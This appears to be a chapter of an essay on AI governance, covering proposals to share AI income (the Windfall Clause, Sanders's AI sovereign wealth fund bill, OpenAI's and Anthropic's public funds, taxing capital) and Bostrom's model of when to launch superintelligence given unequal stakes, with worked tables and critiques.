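A California bill comes closest to the example with three blocs. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would let very large developers use only a set percentage of their computing power for research on frontier AI. The rule would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one very large model, so smaller companies could still grow. At 40 percent, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for this research, and one with 100,000 chips could use 40,000. The rule would divide research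 computing between the large companies according to what they already hold, and the company with a million chips would not have to compensate the other for its larger share.

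## Who should own the income from AI, and how far should sharing reach?

Whoever runs the computers under such limits also collects the income from them, unless the owners are required by law, or have promised, to share part of it. Most people now live mainly on wages. If AI and robots did most of the work, the owners of chips, data centres and models would receive most of the income, and people without savings could have nothing to live on.

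*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals for sharing the income from AI by how much control they give people over capital, the assets that produce that income.

| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Basic services | Free housing, food, healthcare and so on | Only as voters |
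| Basic income | Regular cash payments | Only as voters |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from assets that the state owns | As voters, through a state that is also a shareholder |
| Basic capital | Shares of their own | As shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines of their own that they can shut down | Direct |

Trammell and Ho leave basic services off their scale. Free housing or healthcare would give people about as much control over capital as a basic income, but less choice about what to consume. The order of the scale is also rough, because a state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of scattered shareholders would have.

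### Cash or capital?

Someone who receives $1,000 in cash can pay rent, buy shares or put it towards a family farm, but if the $1,000 comes as shares they may not sell, they get only the dividends. People who think owning capital would make them safer can use a basic income to buy it, so a government that hands out shares instead of cash needs a reason for deciding on their behalf.

Trammell and Ho suggest several reasons not to rely on people to invest for themselves. People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly, like the Russians who sold their privatization vouchers. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone by making it harder for a few very rich people to dominate politics, but one person's shares add so little to this protection that individuals have little reason to buy them for it. A large public fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of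 small savers, especially in private companies that don't accept small investors.

Another argument for ownership is that cash payments might not last. Democracy and the welfare state may have grown after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers, and city life and literacy helped those workers organise. If nobody needs people's labour, a government could stop the payments without fearing a strike.

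Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour earns little, above all the elderly. But pensions are weaker evidence than they look, because old people vote and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old themselves. The owners of an automated economy would not expect ever to live on a basic income. Support for people with severe disabilities from birth is better evidence, since adult taxpayers know they will never be in that position, though this support costs much less than pensions.

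Ownership has a similar weakness, because a government that can cancel a payment may also be able to confiscate shares. But if a company moves abroad, its shareholders keep their dividends, while the government loses much of its power to tax it. Kill switches would go further by letting citizens withdraw capital as strikers withdraw labour. Trammell and Ho use them to illustrate the principle and warn that the risks would be immense if a government introduced them badly.

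Under full cooperation, owners would keep any promise to go on paying, so the choice between cash and shares would matter less. They would still have to decide how much to promise and to whom.

### From the Windfall Clause to public stakes

In 2020, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a forerunner of today's plans. A company that signs it promises to give away part of any enormous future profits for the good of humanity. Like the early deals between states, the promise costs little while nobody knows who will succeed. One illustrative schedule measures profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The table applies it to a world product of $120 trillion.

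| Part of a company's yearly profit | Percentage given away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that made $100 billion would owe nothing, while one that made $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion, or $31 for each person alive.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. It removed the cap in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. A company that makes such a promise voluntarily may later be able to revise it.

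Newer proposals mostly use shares. A company that reinvests everything may report no profit for years while its value rises sharply, and shareholders benefit from that rise.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas that it described in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the paper's plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out how to finance it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If the new shares made up 2.5 percent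 of each company every year and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22 percent after ten years and about half after 27.

According to Quartz (2026), by July Altman and his colleagues had sketched a more definite plan for each major American AI company to give 5 percent of its shares to a government fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions Trump accounts, federal investment accounts for children, as another place for the shares. Putting them there would be closer to basic capital than to a state fund.

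Senator Bernie Sanders wants a stake ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on June 18, 2026, as S. 4825, would tax AI companies by requiring them to issue new shares to the Treasury until it held half of each company. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. The tax would apply to companies with yearly receipts of more than $200 million from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, very large models or advanced robotics. According to the bill's official summary, companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

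A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose directors. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests. Each year the government could spend 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments and services such as healthcare and housing. The plan combines three schemes from the table: a sovereign wealth fund, a basic income and basic services.

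The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The source of the cash is less clear. The payments would take about $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. To cover that with dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because other shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Zuckerman (2026) notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make a profit. The fund could sell shares instead, but that would gradually reduce the public's stake.

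Sanders's office also argues that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but its payments to the public would still shrink if the shares lost value. Payments can vary for political reasons too. Alaska's legislature decides the size of the state's dividend each year, and it was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

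Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. President Trump has also proposed public stakes in AI companies, but as of June the White House had not disclosed how large they should be.

Anthropic plans to keep its fund inside the company. It committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in October, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, which resembles the rising schedule of the Windfall Clause. The announcement is unclear about how fast the stake could grow. If the company's value reached ten times the baseline, the fund could hold 15 percent if each rise is measured from the previous one (five full steps),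 or 41 percent if each step is half of the baseline value (18 steps).

The fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, but it cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support. Anthropic says this pledge and its earlier ones total roughly 20 percent of its shares. On Trammell and Ho's scale, the fund is still philanthropy because the public gets no vote.

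### Would public ownership slow investment?

Opponents of Sanders's bill mostly worry that it would hurt investment and competition. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called it a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that a government presence in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, and analysts told The Center Square that American companies would fall behind rivals and move work abroad. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they could not stop someone from founding a new company abroad.

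The bill's rule on new shares gives these critics a strong argument. Whenever a company sold shares to raise money, it would have to give the Treasury the same number free. Private investors would then put up all the new money but own only half of what it built, so a $10 billion project would have to add more than $20 billion to the company's value before they gained. They would reject a project that added $15 billion, even though it was worth more than it cost. The problem is smaller when a company pays for a project out of its profits, because half of those profits already belong to the public. The Treasury could remove the problem by paying for its half of any new shares.

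Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he may not mind some lost investment. But a penalty on raising money would slow the development of a safe medical system as much as that of a dangerous one.

Zuckerman worries instead that a public fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes an argument from The Guardian that Norway's stakes in oil companies made it harder for the government to push them towards greener policies. Sanders's fund could create similar pressure. If a safety rule cut AI companies' share prices by a tenth, the average American's yearly payment would fall by about $100, and opponents would surely use that to argue against the rule. The bill partly guards against this by letting directors put safety before profit. A fund with a wide range of investments, as OpenAI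 proposes, would also lose less from AI regulation.

### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments could also share the income through taxes, without becoming shareholders. Rich countries now raise most of their revenue from labour. Korinek and Lockwood prove in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the most a government can collect from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero.

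They would turn first to taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages and a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at the rate

t / (1 + t).

With a consumption tax of 25 percent, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, as if the government had taken 20 percent of the money. The tax is the same whether the $100 came from work or from savings, so it still raises revenue from the wealthy after wages have shrunk. It also doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

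Taxing capital can discourage investment. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if they can earn at least 8 percent, and they expect 10. A tax that takes a third of the return leaves them with 6.7 percent, so they don't build. If they expected 30 percent, the same tax would leave 20 and they would go ahead. Economists call the return above the 8 percent investors need a rent, and a government could tax it heavily without losing the investment. Rents can come from land, market power or a dataset that nobody else has.

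In practice it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. If investors put $1 billion into each of ten new companies, nine might fail and the tenth become worth $12 billion. The tenth looks very profitable, but the investors have made only 20 percent overall. If the government takes half of the successful company and refunds nothing for the failures, the investors end up with $6 billion after investing $10 billion. Sanders's tax would have this effect on future companies, because each would owe half its shares once it was large enough.

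Korinek and Lockwood make capital the main source of revenue only at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems do most of the production and use up much of the output, leaving less for people to consume. Society must then decide how much of this capital to harvest each year and how much to let grow. In a simple version of their model, the best harvest rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent. To illustrate with invented numbers, if machines worth $100 trillion grew by 20 percent a year before any harvest, harvesting 4 percent a year would yield $4 trillion at the start and about $78 trillion a year after 20 years. Harvesting 10 percent would yield $10 trillion at the start but only about $67 trillion a year after 20 years.

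OpenAI suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or sustained returns from AI (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It would tax capital sooner than Korinek and Lockwood. They prefer to prepare with sovereign wealth funds, windfall clauses and basic capital, because these insure people against an uncertain future without taxing the normal return on capital. A fund has this advantage if it buys its shares at market prices or accepts them as gifts, but would lose much of it if it took free shares, as Sanders's bill proposes.

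### How far would $7 trillion go?

How much each person gets from a $7 trillion fund depends heavily on who is included. The table assumes that the fund pays out 4 percent a year, slightly less than Sanders proposes, and that all the payments go to one group.

| Group | People | Fund per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | $20,600 | $820 |
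| Everyone alive | 8.2 billion | $850 | $34 |
| Everyone in extreme poverty | 800 million | $8,750 | $350 |

None of these payments could replace a wage. By Zuckerman's figures, Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, about 19 times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. Sanders's fund would have to grow far beyond $7 trillion before anyone could live on its payments.

A smaller payment can do more good if it goes to a poorer person. Suppose a typical American spends $50,000 a year and someone in extreme poverty spends $1,000. An extra $820 raises the American's spending by 1.6 percent, while an extra $34 raises the poor person's by 3.4 percent. If well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, the poor person gains about twice as much from a payment one twenty-fourth the size. Lower prices in most poor countries would widen the difference.

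### Citizenship, contribution, risk and need

The practical argument for a national fund is that the American government can tax American companies and has to answer to American voters. Those voters also paid for many of the universities, courts and roads that the companies use. Norwegians similarly keep the income from Norwegian oil, and few people object.

But AI companies' income comes from all over the world. Suppose a call centre in Manila replaces its staff with an American AI system. Money that used to pay Filipino wages would go to a company in San Francisco, and Sanders's fund would share half the profit among Americans. The Philippines would lose tax revenue just as it had more unemployed people to support. Citizenship may explain why a government looks after its own people first, but it is a poor reason for giving people in Manila nothing.

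Sanders bases his case for sharing mainly on contribution. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that because AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", its wealth must benefit humanity. The bill's findings repeat this argument, but the bill's payments go to people in the United States. Writers in Lagos and programmers in Kraków also helped produce the training data, so if contribution is the reason for sharing, the fund should pay them too.

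Contribution is also hard to measure. If one writer withdrew their books, a large model would hardly change, but without any human writing there would be no model. One way to measure contribution is the Shapley value, which averages the value each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose a company needs text from at least 10 percent of a million equally useful writers to build a model worth 100 units. In about 90 percent of the orders, the company joins after enough writers have, and so adds the full 100 units. It therefore gets about 90 units, and the writers share about 10. If it needs 90 percent of the writers, the shares are reversed. The writers' joint share is roughly the fraction of their text that the company needs, so it will shrink if AI companies learn to train good models on less human text.

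Sharing based on exposure to danger would include more people than sharing based on contribution. The girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues describe contributed nothing to AI, but a catastrophe would kill her too. If that gives her a claim to the income, everyone alive who faces equal danger has an equal claim, which leads to the $34 payment. Whether any payment could make it acceptable to endanger her is a separate question.

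Some people are more exposed to job loss from AI than others. According to Axios, Anthropic has supported capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. That priority would direct money to people with a specific loss, but it would miss those who had no job to lose. It would also pay a well-off lawyer before a poor farmer if AI threatened only the lawyer's work.

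Dividing the income by need leads to the $350 payment and does the most good per dollar. The main objection is that poor people's need has no particular connection to AI. Rich countries could already relieve it from other income, and most give much less than the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. But that doesn't justify leaving poor people out again when a large new source of income appears, especially before anyone has come to depend on it.

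A fund could also divide its payments between these groups. If it gave a tenth of its yearly payout to people in extreme poverty, each of them would receive $35, and each American's payment would fall from $820 to about $740. If the fund then grew a hundredfold, each person in extreme poverty would receive $3,500 a year, about three times the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. Citizens who care mostly about their own country could accept such a rule with little loss if their values are satiable, but less easily if their values are linear.

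### Sharing between countries

Most of the money in current proposals would stay within one country. In the passages that Gardels quotes, OpenAI wants people everywhere to have useful AI, but its wealth fund is for citizens. In its announcement, Anthropic neither limits its fund to Americans nor promises anything to people elsewhere.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that countries could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and income from AI. Computing power would let a country build its own systems, including dangerous ones, so sharing it is hard to reconcile with a limit on AI development. Access is cheaper to provide and easier to control. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that a billion people already use ChatGPT. But more than 2 billion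 people have no internet connection, and a foreign company can withdraw access or raise the price. Money is the most flexible of the three, but governments have been the least willing to share it.

In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and training. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for such a fund. That is about 37 cents per person worldwide, and less than 0.05% of Sanders's $7 trillion. The fund would pay for skills and equipment but not give poorer countries a claim on AI companies' profits.

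The law of the sea comes closer to sharing income. Under the United Nations convention of 1982, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast must pay 1 percent of the value of what it extracts there in the sixth year of production, rising to 7 percent from the twelfth. An international authority distributes the money, giving particular weight to the needs of developing countries. The rule has produced almost no money in four decades, partly because companies have extracted so little that far out, and the United States never joined the convention. Governments agreed to these percentages before anyone knew how much the resources would be worth. Under the Windfall Clause, companies would likewise commit to sharing their profits before they knew how large those profits would be.

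Governments may also share benefits to persuade others to accept limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty could similarly offer access or money to countries that agree not to build superintelligence themselves. But like the early deals between leading states, such offers would mostly favour countries that could otherwise build it, even though people elsewhere face the same danger and often need the money more.

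## How soon should the risk be taken when people stand to gain unequally?

Income can be divided unequally, but everyone has the same launch date for superintelligence. A launch that goes wrong could kill both an 85-year-old woman with heart disease and a child. But the woman may die before any new medicine arrives, while the child could wait decades for researchers to make the launch safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out which date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view, so he leaves out people who might live later, whom an impersonal view would also count. This surprised many readers, because Bostrom is known for arguing that humanity should reduce existential risk for the sake of future generations. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery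 for an otherwise fatal condition, and he rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

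(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97.1 percent. In general, the break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of years left now to years left after success.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success adds only 20 years. The table applies both assumptions to people of different ages.

| Years left now | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
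|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 66.7% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25.0% |

If a successful launch added 1,400 years to each person's life, all three people would raise their life expectancy by accepting a 95 percent risk of death. If it added only 20 years, they would disagree, because a launch with a 50 percent risk would raise the first person's life expectancy from 10 years to 15 but cut the third person's from 60 to 40.

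Hardship, like age, raises the break-even risk. If someone has 40 years left and success would add 20, the break-even risk is 33 percent if life afterwards is as good as now, 67 percent if it is twice as good and 93 percent if it is ten times as good. Someone in severe poverty or constant pain could therefore gain from a launch that would be a very bad gamble for a comfortable person of the same age.

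These figures assume that everyone receives the new medicine. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk for humanity would be about 1 in 80,000. An ordinary person with 40 years left and a 1 percent chance of receiving the treatment would break even at a risk of 25 percent. A binding promise of universal access would therefore give poor people a reason to accept an earlier launch.

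### When to stop waiting

Waiting while safety research reduces the risk may be better for people than either extreme. Let m₀ be a person's yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and k the rate at which that risk falls.

Take someone with 40 years left, so that m₀ is 0.025, and suppose the risk is 50 percent and k is 0.1. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, which is worth about 70 years of life expectancy (5 percent of 1,400). It also brings a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch and missing a prospect worth 700 years, which costs 17.5 years. Waiting is clearly better at this point. As the risk falls, though, each further year of research removes less of it, and the prospect that an early death would destroy becomes more valuable. The gain and the cost of waiting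 are equal when

kp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

where the 1 stands for the year of ordinary life that the person enjoys while waiting. Solving for p gives the stopping rule: launch when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀).

Appendix A of Bostrom's paper expresses the same result as a date. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls exponentially, the best wait is

t* = (1/k) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

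or zero if the risk is already below the threshold. The table uses a starting risk of 50 percent and k = 0.1. It also shows how many years each person could expect to live if the launch took place on each of the three dates.

| Years left now | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Launch after 1 month | Launch after 9.5 years | Launch after 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.6% | About 1 month | 700 | 443 | 337 |
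| 40 | 19.4% | 9.5 years | 704 | 899 | 885 |
| 60 | 13.7% | 13 years | 705 | 973 | 985 |

Almost everyone in this example wants superintelligence eventually, but at very different times. The person with 10 years left would lose more than half of their life expectancy if the launch came after 13 years, while the person with 60 years left would lose more than a quarter of theirs if it came after a month. The person with 60 years left would lose little from a launch after 9.5 years, so the main conflict is with people who will probably die soon.

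In Bostrom's own table, the wait for someone with 40 years left is 9.4 years, because he describes progress as a 10 percent fall in risk each year, which makes k slightly larger than 0.1. With the same starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. The wait is short when progress is very slow because waiting barely reduces the risk, and when progress is very fast because the risk soon becomes low enough to take. A LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model found a mistake in the table. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

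### Choosing one date for two people

Bargaining rules can also determine a launch date. Suppose the people with 10 and 60 years left to live must agree on a date, and superintelligence never arrives if they fail. Each person's gain is then how much the agreed date raises their life expectancy above its current level.

| Rule | Wait | Risk at launch | Expected years, person with 10 left | Expected years, person with 60 left |
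|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 10 months | 46% | 696 | 746 |
| Nash | 3.3 years | 36% | 648 | 852 |
| Utilitarian sum | 4.0 years | 34% | 627 | 875 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.2 years | 33% | 621 | 881 |

All four dates are much closer to the older person's choice of one month than to the younger person's choice of 13 years, because the older person loses life expectancy faster when the date moves. But the choice between these rules changes the risk of killing everyone by up to 13 percentage points.

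The younger person could compensate the older one for accepting a later launch. The compensation would have to come during the wait, since a share of the income from superintelligence is worth nothing to someone who dies before the launch. It might include better care or more research on the diseases of old age, which would also make the wait less harmful.

### Death rates that rise with age

A constant death rate makes the mathematics simple, but it describes people badly. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which studies how the risk of extinction affects people's concern for the future, calls a similar assumption by the economist Olivier Blanchard an elegant but not fully realistic model of "perpetual youth". In such a model, a person expected to live another 40 years is still expected to live another 40 a decade later, if they survive. They also have a 22 percent chance of dying within that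 decade, which is far too high for most 40-year-olds.

The stopping rule still works if m₀ is the person's death rate at the time of the decision. For a 40-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of dying is roughly 0.2 percent and doubles about every eight years. This person can expect to live about 38 more years. With the same starting risk and progress as before, their best wait is about 18 years, almost twice as long as under a constant death rate. An 80-year-old on the same path can expect to live about eight more years, and their best wait is about 20 months.

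Bostrom's average has the same problem. A death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 205 million deaths worldwide each year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population. At that rate, the best policy would be to wait about 21 years, until the risk fell to about 6 percent. The best date for people now alive would be somewhat sooner, because their death rate will rise as they age. Even so, using a constant 2.5 percent death rate makes Bostrom's case for speed look considerably stronger than it is.

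Because death rates rise with age, the launch could be postponed when younger people take over the decision. Suppose today's 40-year-olds plan to launch in 18 years, and a new group of 40-year-olds is in charge by then. The new group is less likely to die soon than the first group, now aged 58, so it postpones the launch. If 40-year-olds always made the decision, they would wait about 37 years, until the risk was down to 1.3 percent. Bostrom warns in a footnote that a dominant government or international body could keep delaying in this way. One LessWrong reader worried that recalculating the best wait each year might postpone the launch forever. In the simple model, where the death rate is constant, that can't happen if safety keeps improving, because the risk at which people should launch never changes.

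### Impatience and very long lives

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one next year. Many people discount the future for two reasons. First, someone who may die before a benefit arrives should give it less weight, and *The Paradox of Doom* notes that mortality alone can produce this kind of discounting. Bostrom already includes this through the death rate. He then adds the second reason, pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later.

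A small amount of impatience changes the results a great deal. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the prospect of 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and that of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for an immediate launch falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore holds only if people today care as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about their lives next year.

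The effect of impatience on the best launch date depends on how good life after the launch would be. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to a person with 40 years left to live and a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Quality of life after success | Best wait with no discounting | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
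| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

An impatient person is less willing to risk the next few decades if success only makes life longer, because most of the benefit lies centuries away. If success also makes life much better, they want that improvement soon.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom represents this by valuing L years of life at about L^0.74, an exponent consistent with studies in health economics. With this valuation, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years in the case where life becomes twice as good. Even this more cautious person would then accept a 20.6 percent risk at launch that everyone dies.

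The studies behind that figure concern lives of ordinary length, so extending it to 1,400 years is largely a guess. Someone with satiable values might care much less about the later centuries. For example, if a person fulfils a fraction L/(L + 40) of their wants by living L years, then 40 years fulfils half of them and 1,400 years fulfils 97 percent. Without discounting or any improvement in the quality of life, this person's break-even risk is 49 percent, about half that of someone with linear values.

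### A pause after the system exists

Progress on safety may speed up once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Researchers can then test the real system, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the following year. After that, the easier problems are gone and the rate drops back to 5 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it is 39 percent when AGI arrives and 20 percent after a pause of 1.3 years. Waiting another five years would only reduce it to 16 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years, using the moderate values for discounting and diminishing returns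 and assuming life becomes twice as good.

Bostrom then supposes that people could also hurry through the first phase. In the same scenario, they would do best to build AGI immediately and launch after the same 1.3-year pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would accept a 26 percent risk, 6 percentage points higher than before, to get the benefits five years earlier.

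The advice to pause is more persuasive than the advice to hurry. Pausing makes sense whenever researchers learn much more from working with the finished system than from working with its predecessors. The case for hurrying depends on more doubtful assumptions, especially that five years of preparation achieve less than 16 months of tests at the end, and that rushing doesn't make the system itself more dangerous. Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the pattern and advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

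With a fixed date, people also can't act on what researchers learn along the way. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, for example, fails 30 percent of the time. People start out unsure how dangerous the system is and update their estimate after each test. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 percent a year before then, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, where AGI is already available, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, because people launch sooner after good results. Parties who share their results honestly could agree in advance on how those results will determine when to launch, instead of arguing over a date.

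The best pause also depends on people's risk of dying from other causes. In a scenario where AGI is available now and carries a 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medical advances reduced death rates to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years for people who discount the future by 1.5 percent instead of 3. If AI short of superintelligence made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping terrorists make biological weapons, people would have reason to wait less.

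Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or continue in secret, and governments might exempt their armies. Full cooperation would prevent most of these. But a temporary pause might still become a permanent ban, and AI capabilities might still jump suddenly when developers resumed work with much better computers.

### Does priority for the worse off favour speed?

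Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch. Poor and sick people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many old or sick people can't wait for better odds. In the two-person example, giving double weight to the person with 10 years left would move the utilitarian date from 4.0 years to just over 2 years.

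People in poor countries are younger on average, but they also tend to die younger. According to Bostrom, people in rich countries have slightly more years left on average, so age doesn't reverse the argument for the world's poor by giving them a reason to wait.

A harder problem is deciding whether an old person is worse off than a young one. Bostrom sets out four ways to judge this. The table applies them to two invented people, a 75-year-old who can expect to live to 87 and a 20-year-old who can expect to live to 90 because medicine will keep improving.

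| What counts | The 75-year-old | The 20-year-old | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left | 12 | 70 | The older person | Sooner |
| Years already lived | 75 | 20 | The younger person | Later |
| Total years | 87 | 90 | The older person, slightly | Slightly sooner |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | Full | 50 years short | The younger person | Much later |

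Bostrom rejects counting only the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has had fewer years but doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the medicine, since both will die at the same age without it. Counting the total years each person would live explains this better.

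The "full cup" view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, while living much longer adds little. It favours delay because it discounts much of the benefit of a 1,400-year life and gives priority to young people, who would lose the most from a failed launch. Old people, whose cups are already full, would have little at stake.

Bostrom argues that this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If medicine restored someone's health at 80, their next decade could be as valuable as any earlier one. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor conditions, but weaker evidence about fairness, because a healthy 80-year-old might greatly enjoy another 50 years and still agree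 that a 20-year-old should come first.

Even counting total years doesn't clearly favour speed, because the result depends on whether priority goes to people with poor prospects (ex ante) or to people whose lives turn out short (ex post). Suppose the 75-year-old and the 20-year-old can launch now at a risk of 50 percent or wait 15 years and launch at 10 percent. If they wait, the older person is certain to die at 85 and the younger to survive until the launch. A successful launch gives each survivor another 1,400 years. The next table uses the logarithm of a person's total years as the prioritarian measure, so an extra year counts for more in a short life.

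| Method | Launch now | Wait 15 years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up expected years | 1,495 | 1,380 | Launch now |
| Give priority by expected lifespan (ex ante) | 5.75 | 5.04 | Launch now |
| Give priority by actual lifespan (ex post) | 4.75 | 4.93 | Wait |

The older person is much worse off under a delay if we judge by prospects. But the person with the shortest life in any of the outcomes is a 20-year-old who dies in a failed launch, and the ex post method, which judges by outcomes, gives this death great weight. So Bostrom's prioritarian argument is sound only if priority depends on prospects or the risk is already low. The argument also needs to be modified for people who care about their families. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry for hers, though Bostrom expects these wishes roughly to cancel out.

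### A break-even risk is not an acceptable risk

Critics mostly object to what Bostrom leaves out and to how others may use his result, and few dispute his arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom fears that AI company leaders will read the paper as permission to race. He calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone objects to it. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions whether people consent to the gamble, which is a separate question from whether it raises their life expectancy.

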